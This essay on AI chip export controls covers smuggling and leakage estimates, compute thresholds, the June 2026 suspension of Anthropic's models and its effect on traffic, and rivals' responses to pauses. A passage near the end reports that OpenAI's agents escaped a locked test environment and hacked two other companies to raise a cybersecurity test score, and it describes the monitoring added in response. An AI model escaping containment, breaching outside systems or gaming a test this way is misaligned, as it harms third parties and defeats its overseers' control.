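In one of the largest court cases, a Texas businessman and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The businessman and his company pleaded guilty. In a related complaint, prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with the name of a fake company and declared the chips as generic computer parts. The government announced the case in the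 same week that Trump approved legal sales of the H200.

At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100 equivalents, so this network handled less than 0.03 percent of the total.

Court cases cover only the smugglers who get caught. The think tank CNAS estimated that the whole trade brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At the same price, 140,000 chips would have cost about $4.2 billion. The *Financial Times* reported a similar rate the following year, with at least $1 billion worth of chips smuggled in the three months after the H20 restriction.

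Calculating a leakage rate also requires an estimate of the sales that the controls prevented. TBPN Digest reports that Nvidia could sell $55 billion of chips a year in China without restrictions. On that figure, smuggling at the median estimate replaced about 8 percent of the lost sales. A large estimate of lost sales helps Nvidia's case for reopening the market, and a smaller one would mean a higher leakage rate.

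Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The admission is credible because it could lead to tighter controls on Nvidia's own sales, but it doesn't narrow the range of estimates. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang adds that no company can stop smuggling alone and denies that he believed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, was diverting chips to China.

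### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can use a chip without bringing it into China. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The controls mainly covered hardware that crossed a border, so Chinese companies could often legally rent the same chips from foreign data centres. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that a Shanghai company had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's newest chips in Indonesia.

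Nobody has a reliable total for the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but national shares suggest a rough ceiling. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States had about three quarters of cluster performance in May 2025, China had 15 percent, and all other countries had about 10 percent. If Chinese companies had rented all of the chips in those other countries, they would have had about a third as much computing power as the United States, including the chips in China. The ceiling has probably risen since, because companies have been building large data centres in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States.

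The American government can cut off rented chips more easily than smuggled ones, because a data centre has a fixed location and an owner who wants to keep buying from Nvidia. Gomes cites a 2024 count of 101 public cloud regions with AI chips, 52 of them outside the United States and China. That is few enough to monitor, though the count leaves out private data centres.

### Chips made in China

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. A US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Its leading chip at the time, the 910C, had about four fifths of the H100's listed computing speed, so 200,000 of them would equal about 160,000 H100s. Nvidia's $55 billion of potential sales would be about 1.8 million H100s at $30,000 each, so Huawei could replace about 9 percent of them. Adding this to the median smuggling estimate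 gives a leakage rate of around 16 percent, not counting rented chips. This figure is very rough because it combines estimates from different years and assumes that chips do useful work in proportion to their listed speed.

But output has been growing. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. So an estimate from 2025 probably understates leakage over a longer period.

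Controls on chipmaking equipment slow the growth of Chinese chipmaking because Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines used by TSMC, a Taiwanese company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and that Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power while Huawei has a small but growing share. Some of Huawei's supply also came from TSMC, which stopped shipments to a Chinese customer in 2024 after a TSMC component turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Some purchases that appeared to shift to Chinese chips had therefore shifted to chips made in Taiwan.

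It's unclear how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused. China was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022, and Huawei had been selling AI chips since 2019. But the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have chosen Nvidia. Huang's argument that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology depends on this effect. The argument is reasonable, although his company would make the sales. The counterargument is that Chinese factories could sell every chip they made in 2025, so their sales were limited by production rather than demand. While that holds, each additional Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei.

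### Two readings of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed close to the best American reasoning models. R1 was built on an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, which was trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. Gomes concludes that export controls alone cannot prevent highly capable models from emerging. That is clearly right, but it doesn't settle whether the controls caused DeepSeek's efficiency or merely failed to stop it.

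On one reading, scarcity forced DeepSeek to find more efficient methods, so the restriction shifted effort from buying chips to improving software. Some direct evidence supports this. The H800 had slower connections between chips than the versions sold elsewhere, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote special code to keep data moving across them. An American laboratory with full-speed chips had less reason to write such code.

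The other reading is that efficiency was improving everywhere and DeepSeek would have improved without the controls. A simple estimate of training compute supports this. For each fragment of text in the training data, a training run takes roughly six operations per parameter active at that step. V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, are around 2 × 10^25.

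*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) quotes an older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, matching GPT-4 in December 2024 would have taken about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, close to what DeepSeek used for V3. V3 was somewhat better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was ahead of this trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year, and V3 looks unexceptional against that trend.

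Companies that could buy any chip they wanted have also become much more efficient. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. American export controls can't explain that, but competition and the cost of chips seem to be enough to.

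The second reading therefore explains more of what happened, though the controls probably did influence which methods DeepSeek chose. If DeepSeek would have found most of its methods anyway, its efficiency is not leakage, and the controls still prevented it from doing more with the same methods and more chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that chip bans were a bigger problem for the company than money.

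More chips would also have made some of those methods more valuable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, the same technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A developer with few chips can therefore copy a leader's method and get less out of it than the leader does.

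### Whether the controls slowed China

China appears much further behind the United States in computing power than in model performance. Epoch AI's shares imply that the United States has five times as much AI computing power as China. The website *US vs China*, using an earlier version of the same data that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance, lists 850,000 H100-equivalents for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of nearly eight. The same website puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in 2023.

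That decline is misleading because the 2023 figures are differences in test scores, while the 2026 figure comes from Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If the leading ratings are around 1,500, a 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points, and users would prefer the American model in roughly 56 of 100 comparisons. The models may differ more on difficult work than in everyday conversation. BestHub adds that DeepSeek R1 briefly matched the leading American model in February 2025, so the gap had widened again by March 2026.

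A gap measured in time is easier to interpret. The best Chinese models trail by some months, which is less than the difference in computing power would predict. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a country with a fifth of the computing power needs about 11 months of progress to make up the difference, or about 18 months if it falls threefold. Chinese developers may trail by less than this because they copy leaders or devote more of their chips to training. National totals are also a poor guide to frontier development, since the leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

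None of these comparisons shows what the controls achieved, because we can't observe how many chips China would have bought without them. American companies would have had more computing power even without the controls. *US vs China* puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Those figures leave out much Chinese state funding, but a 23-fold difference in private investment could easily produce a fivefold difference in chips.

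Europe is of limited use as a comparison for China. Developers in the European Union could buy all the American chips they could afford, and they have still fallen further behind than Chinese developers, so access to chips is not sufficient for reaching the frontier. But Chinese developers have more engineers and a larger home market, so we can't infer from Europe's record how far they would have got with the same access.

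The controls are also limited as evidence about displacement and safety because of their aim. The United States wanted to slow a rival and keep advanced AI from the Chinese military. It neither asked Chinese laboratories to take more care nor restricted its own. So the record doesn't include a measurement of the risk ratio, and a slower DeepSeek would count as a success for the policy even if the world were no safer. A pause by American companies would also differ from the controls because it would restrict the leaders instead of a follower.

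The evidence is more relevant to one part of a pause, the proposed ban on selling chips to countries that don't take part. Four years of controls suggest that such a ban would leave a determined country short of chips but still able to train models some months behind the frontier.

### How compute thresholds loosen

Laws that regulate AI by training compute have a problem similar to that of the first chip rule, because compute is only a proxy for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, so on Kaplan's figures most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it.

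If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then t years later a run of 10^25 operations achieves what would have taken 10^25 × g^t operations with the original methods. The table shows how quickly the equivalent number of operations grows.

| Years after the threshold is set | Equivalent of a 10^25 run at threefold gains | At sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
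| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 |

At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about 15 months. To keep covering the same capability, a regulator would have to halve the threshold every four to five months, or every seven to eight months if the gains were threefold.

The current rate could be even higher. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined OpenAI's records of how well its models predict text before later stages of training. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the models' measured capabilities did not speed up as much, so multiplying the sixfold figure by seven would be wrong.

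Little of this loosening is displacement. Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to train efficiently, and there is no sign that it kept its models small to avoid a law. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect the company more than most other developers.

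A stricter limit could still cause substitution, because developers have other ways to improve a model. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that most laws assumed progress would come from larger initial training runs, just as companies were turning to models that use more computing power on each answer. Radar Digital gives Kaplan's example of three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which predicted text almost equally well after initial training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

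Kaplan therefore expects that a limit on initial training alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could make models harder to align with what their developers intend. In that case the risk ratio would be above 1. A threshold that counts every stage of training would remove this incentive, but developers would still have an incentive to use more computing power after training.

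David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute leading models use and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure of 10^27 for leading models is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's disclosure, unless Anthropic's strongest models or its competitors' models use far more compute than most Claude models do.

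That uncertainty also affects proposals for international agreements, many of which rely on inspectors finding large clusters of chips. The day after Kaplan's article, backslashN (2026), in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure very bad news for these plans, since unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish's wording covered only "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, so the most capable ones could have needed more computing power. Nesov guessed that even the newest methods would need about 10^26 operations to match Anthropic's strongest model from earlier in the year.

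If all 5,300 chips in the Texas smuggling case had reached one buyer and run at 40 percent of their listed speed, they could have completed a training run of 10^25 operations in about eight weeks, or one of 10^26 in about a year and a half. With a sixfold yearly improvement in training methods, a buyer who waited a year to start could use the same chips to train a model as capable as the one from the larger run in about three months.

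## What happened when access to AI models was cut off

In June 2026 the US government restricted two finished AI models, and their users lost access within hours. Chip controls work more slowly, by making new models harder to build.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

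According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The Associated Press reported the shutdown that evening in a story ABC News published as *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

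Access returned in stages, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with stricter filters. Some news reports describe the gap as two weeks and others as three. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the order as in force from 12 to 30 June, which is 18 days. Lawyers cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observed that no government had previously enforced export controls on access to a running model. Earlier controls covered shipments of chips or transfers of model weights.

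The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could do everything the report described. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. But if the conclusion is right, anyone who wanted those abilities could have gotten them elsewhere from the first day, and the leakage rate for them could have been close to 1.

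Mythos 5 was harder to replace, because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Institutions in about 15 countries had gained access to Mythos models by then, and Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Nobody has published figures on what these institutions used in the meantime, so the measurements below cover only Fable 5 and the wider market.

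### Traffic on OpenRouter

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from competing companies. *Quantitative Analysis*, an article on the website yage.ai, adds up the tokens, or fragments of text, that each company's models processed on OpenRouter each week.

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June (Fable 5 launched) | 23–29 June | Change since launch week, in points |
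|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points between the week Fable 5 launched and the last full week of the suspension. Over the same period, the share of Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM, rose from zero to 6.7 percent. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost, and that the suspension gave GLM a position it would not otherwise have had.

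The table alone gives some reasons for doubt. Anthropic's share in the launch week was unusually high because of Fable 5. Measured from the week before, Anthropic lost 1.5 points. OpenRouter's total traffic also grew from about 24 trillion tokens a week to 32 trillion during June, so Anthropic handled roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week and 5.6 trillion in the last. Its traffic fell by only about 5 percent after the launch week and stayed well above its pre-launch level.

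Shares on OpenRouter also move a lot without any government order. No one had suspended MiniMax's or DeepSeek's models, but MiniMax lost 4.3 points over the same period that Anthropic lost 3.1, and DeepSeek lost 4.4 points in the week before the suspension could have had much effect.

The zero for GLM is also slightly too low. The same article's daily figures show an older model, GLM-5.1, at about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2 percent of the total. Z.ai still grew very fast, but it already had some customers.

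### Whether the suspension caused the switch

GLM-5.2, the model behind Z.ai's growth, came out at almost the same time as the suspension. Z.ai gave it to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). It cost a tenth as much as Fable 5, according to figures in *Quantitative Analysis*. A strong new model at that price would have attracted users even without the suspension.

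Daily traffic helps separate the effects of the two events, because Fable 5 was gone for three full days before GLM-5.2 reached the router. Z.ai's older model handled 42 billion tokens on Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday, all below its usual 63 billion. Its traffic should have risen on those days if the suspension alone had sent people to Z.ai. Z.ai's traffic jumped to 262 billion tokens on Tuesday 16 June, the day it announced the new model on the router, and to 600 billion on Wednesday.

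(Most of Tuesday's jump, oddly, went to the *old* model, which then collapsed by Friday. Software that automatically chooses a model might explain this, or developers trying both versions by hand. The traffic logs needed to tell are not public.)

This is decent evidence that the new model mattered more than the suspension, but it doesn't rule out a combined effect. GLM-5.1 may have been too weak to replace Fable 5, leaving people who lost Fable 5 without a suitable substitute until GLM-5.2 arrived.

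Other launches show that a new open-weight model can gain users quickly without an American model being withdrawn. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, when Fable 5 was back on sale. On a competing service run by the software company Vercel, daily traffic to K3 tripled between its launch week and the end of the month, and Moonshot's total traffic more than quadrupled. No American model had been withdrawn when DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, but *Quantitative Analysis* also cites an estimate from the research organisation RAND that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 percent within two months of that release.

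Chinese models already led OpenRouter before June, although some commentators read that month as a move from American models to Chinese ones. Gordon reports that Chinese models held the top four places in the week the order came. Park, summarising a CNBC investigation for Forkast, reports that they have handled at least 30 percent of American companies' traffic on the router every week since 8 February, up from an average of 11 percent over the previous year. The five Chinese companies in the table had 67.6 percent of all traffic in the launch week and 65.8 percent two weeks later, so losses at the other listed Chinese companies offset GLM's gain. Companies outside the table gained almost five points, and some of these may be Chinese too.

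The longer trend toward Chinese models continued after Fable 5 returned. By mid-July, they accounted for a record 58 percent of American firms' tokens on OpenRouter, according to an August article in Fortune (2026), which attributes this to their low price relative to their capabilities. The suspension can't explain the first four months of the trend, which began in February, but it may have done lasting damage to trust in American suppliers that contributed later.

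The before-and-after comparison could understate the effect. Fable 5 was four days old and gaining users quickly when it disappeared. The right comparison is with the traffic it would have had by late June, which might have been much higher than in its launch week.

### Other measures, and what happened when Fable 5 returned

People who use a router are a poor sample of AI customers, because routers are designed to make switching easy. According to *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, from the corporate payments company Ramp, 5.8 percent of businesses that spent money on AI in June used platforms that offer many companies' models. These businesses spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the median AI-spending business. Of these businesses, 93.2 percent also paid Anthropic, so most were adding models rather than switching suppliers.

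The suspension did not visibly reduce the share of businesses in Ramp's data that pay Anthropic. That share rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4 percent, and by another 1.1 points in July. But a business counts as a customer whether it spends twenty dollars or a million, and nearly everyone who lost Fable 5 could keep paying for another Claude model, so the share could hide a fall in spending.

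Vercel's monthly reports also measure spending and volume, and its customers mostly run finished applications. Fable 5 caught on quickly there. According to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), within four days it was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, the established Claude model. Anthropic's share of spending then fell from 65 percent in May to 61 percent in June, and returned to 65 percent in July.

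The four-point swing may be a temporary loss caused by the suspension, but it seems to be within the normal range, since Anthropic's share in April was about the same as in June. GLM-5.2 also grew quickly on Vercel, where its daily traffic rose about fiftyfold in its first two weeks. This hardly affected spending, since all the open-weight laboratories together accounted for less than 4 percent of the June total.

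Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 came back, its daily traffic returned almost exactly to the level from before the order, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Vercel concludes that the work returned but came from different customers.

This is weaker evidence of lost customers than it sounds, because Fable 5 was available for only four days in June but for all of July, so many more teams had time to try it. If 100 teams used it in June and all of them returned in July alongside 900 new teams, nine in ten July teams would still be new. But daily traffic stayed the same even though many more teams used the model. Either some of the heavy early users stayed away, or everyone used it less once the novelty wore off.

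Two sources suggest that Anthropic did lose business in June. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered that month, largely because of the order, but has since rebounded. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, which is based on card payments, shows OpenAI leading Anthropic by 50 percent of spending to 48 in June, and Anthropic leading by 68 to 30 in July. If the suspension caused that swing, much of the switching was to another American company. However, Slash warns that occasional large bills distort its data. Its index of total AI spending fell from 782 in May to 474 in June and then jumped to 990, which makes it too erratic to be strong evidence about one model.

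Price turned out to be a bigger obstacle to the use of Fable 5 than the government was. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, the model accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in the first month after it returned. The new filters and usage limits probably also reduced its use. Still, if so few customers wanted Fable 5 at full price when it was available, probably few urgently needed a replacement in June.

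The most likely account is that most people who lost Fable 5 went back to the Claude model they had used the week before, some tried OpenAI or GLM-5.2, and open-weight models kept growing about as they would have anyway. This fits the earlier argument that withdrawing a product causes more switching once users have built it into their work, which hardly anyone had done with Fable 5 after four days.

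### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the US government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, an unreleased model. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy wanted it to go first to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the government had made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

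OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to the order against Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported that day. The White House then cleared the model. OpenAI set the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). Most customers therefore waited about 13 days longer than the approved companies.

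There is no sign that OpenAI lost customers because of this. Its share of traffic on OpenRouter rose slightly during June, from a low base. After the release, Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, quickly made up a quarter of the OpenAI tokens that businesses in Ramp's sample bought. Hammond reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew 35 percent in the first part of the quarter.

A two-week delay is a very mild test. Nobody had work that depended on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI was telling customers that it would arrive within weeks, so waiting made sense. In Reppetto's classification this is displacement in time, since the postponed use mostly just started later. If a model were held back for a year with no promised release date, customers would have a much stronger reason to settle on something else.

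### Earlier bans on ChatGPT

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off everywhere, so nobody could keep using it by disguising their location, as people do when restrictions apply only in certain countries.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The regulator was worried about the legal basis for training on such data and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after making changes. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the sudden block as a quasi-experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered.

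Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people were getting around the ban. Virtual private networks (VPNs) and the Tor browser can make a user appear to be in another country. The researchers compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries, chosen so that searches for such tools and use of Tor had followed the same path as in Italy before the ban. Once the ban began, both rose significantly in Italy relative to that mix. They conclude that users quickly found ways around the block but lost some working time in the process.

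Programmers are unlikely to have relied on ChatGPT so heavily that losing it halved their output, since it was only four months old. A later paper by the same two economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used a larger sample of over 36,000 GitHub users and found that experienced programmers did less well on routine tasks during the ban, while the output of less experienced ones briefly improved. The evidence that people got around the ban is more convincing than the estimate of lost output, although a rise in VPN searches doesn't show how many people got back into ChatGPT.

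OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in some countries, including China and Russia. In *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy tested whether scientists in these countries used it anyway. They trained a classifier to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and applied it to preprint abstracts. By August 2023 it flagged about 12.6 percent of preprints overall, and a higher share in countries without official access than in those with it.

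One explanation is that scientists who write in a second language have more reason to use ChatGPT, and many of them work in China. Bao and colleagues therefore compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found more use where OpenAI did not allow it. The gap also appeared before a major Chinese alternative was widely available. The restriction did not stop scientists from using ChatGPT, though these findings do not show that it increased use.

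Programmers seem to have been easier to keep from using ChatGPT. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by 25 percent relative to similar Russian and Chinese websites within six months of ChatGPT's release. If Russian and Chinese programmers had used ChatGPT as freely as programmers elsewhere, activity on their own websites should have fallen at about the same rate. Quispe and Grijalba (2024) found a compatible result in GitHub data, where programming activity grew more in countries with access to ChatGPT than in countries without it.

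Blocking access by country therefore often fails against people with a strong reason to get around it, and less often against everyone else. The June directive was formally even narrower, since it applied only to foreign nationals. If Anthropic had tried to enforce it by checking users' locations, many of the people it targeted would presumably have used a VPN, and foreign nationals living in the United States would not have needed one. Switching the models off for everybody prevented that, but it also took them away from Americans, whom the order did not cover.

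### Switching models and moving development

All of this is evidence about users. It is much harder to find any development that moved because of these restrictions.

The strongest claim that the order prompted other developers to release models comes from an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Within days of the order, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, the city government of Rio de Janeiro released an open model, and the Japanese company Sakana launched Fugu Ultra, which it advertised as free of export-control risk. The article describes all three announcements as deliberate responses. This is plainly true of the marketing. Z.ai posted that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules", a clear reference to Anthropic's trouble.

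But GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and subscribers were using it the day after the order, so Z.ai must have trained it well before anyone knew that Fable 5 would be suspended. At most, the suspension changed what Z.ai wrote in its announcement or when it published the weights. Rio's model was an adaptation of one that the Chinese company Alibaba had already released. Sakana's system, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, was a small model that coordinates others.

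The order did not restrict Anthropic's development either, except perhaps through its foreign employees, who lost access to models the company had built. Anthropic could keep training models, and it launched another, Opus 5, in late July. A development restriction would have forced it to stop that training or move it elsewhere. Moving training takes far more work than changing models on Vercel, which takes one line of code.

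Switching can still affect development indirectly, by helping other developers raise or earn money. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 percent on the Monday after the order, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise funds for its next model. But investors were also reacting to GLM-5.2, and the shares had already risen more than eightfold since January. The open-weight laboratories' share of customer spending on Vercel also more than doubled in July, to 8.6 percent, with nearly all of the growth going to Moonshot and Z.ai. Fable 5 was back by then, so the suspension explains at most part of that growth.

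Governments may respond more slowly than customers. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that countries that see Washington limit access to the best models have a strong incentive to build their own. South Korea was already funding a national competition to build one. A new national model takes years and many chips, so even if the events of June 2026 led some government to start one, that month's traffic could not have shown it.

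## How AI developers and governments respond when others hold back

The June order did not restrict Anthropic's training, but a month later OpenAI held back some of its own training. That is much closer to what people mean by a pause, and it gave rivals a chance to respond.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety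 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company stopped certain frontier training for two weeks, including some for its next model, Astra, and then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It kept some larger reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer. In August it slowed Astra's release after early evidence that the model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk.

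Anthropic did not follow OpenAI, saying its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were slowing some releases or giving models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping.

Rivals can decline to match a pause without expanding because of it. Evidence of displacement would have to show that Anthropic, Google or a Chinese laboratory trained more in those weeks than it otherwise would have. Two weeks is too short to buy chips, hire researchers or plan a new training run. Anthropic launched Opus 5 in late July, but it must have started training that model well before OpenAI's announcement. Because e in the leakage formula is close to zero over so short a period, we can learn very little from the episode about what rivals would do during a year-long pause.

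The lasting burden on OpenAI is its new monitoring. Constantin reports that the system checks every token for signs of dangerous activity, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power required. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If training methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, they offset a 20 percent increase in computing power in about five weeks. Adopting the monitoring therefore causes a one-time delay of about five weeks. That could decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the best model at a given moment, but it is much less than either company's lead over the best Chinese developers.

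### What the safety frameworks promise

Companies have also written down what they will do if a competitor proceeds without equal safeguards. Anthropic has changed its answer twice.

| Framework | If a competitor goes ahead with weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
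| Anthropic, from October 2024 | Might lower its required safeguards if the competitor's actions pose a serious risk to the world, and would then press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Keeps its existing protections, but does not commit to the stronger industry-wide standard on its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Might lower its safeguards, under three conditions |

According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, older versions of the policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could relax if others did not match them. The new version starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. They at first disliked the rewrite, especially the loss of the commitment to pause, but came to prefer it, on balance, to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

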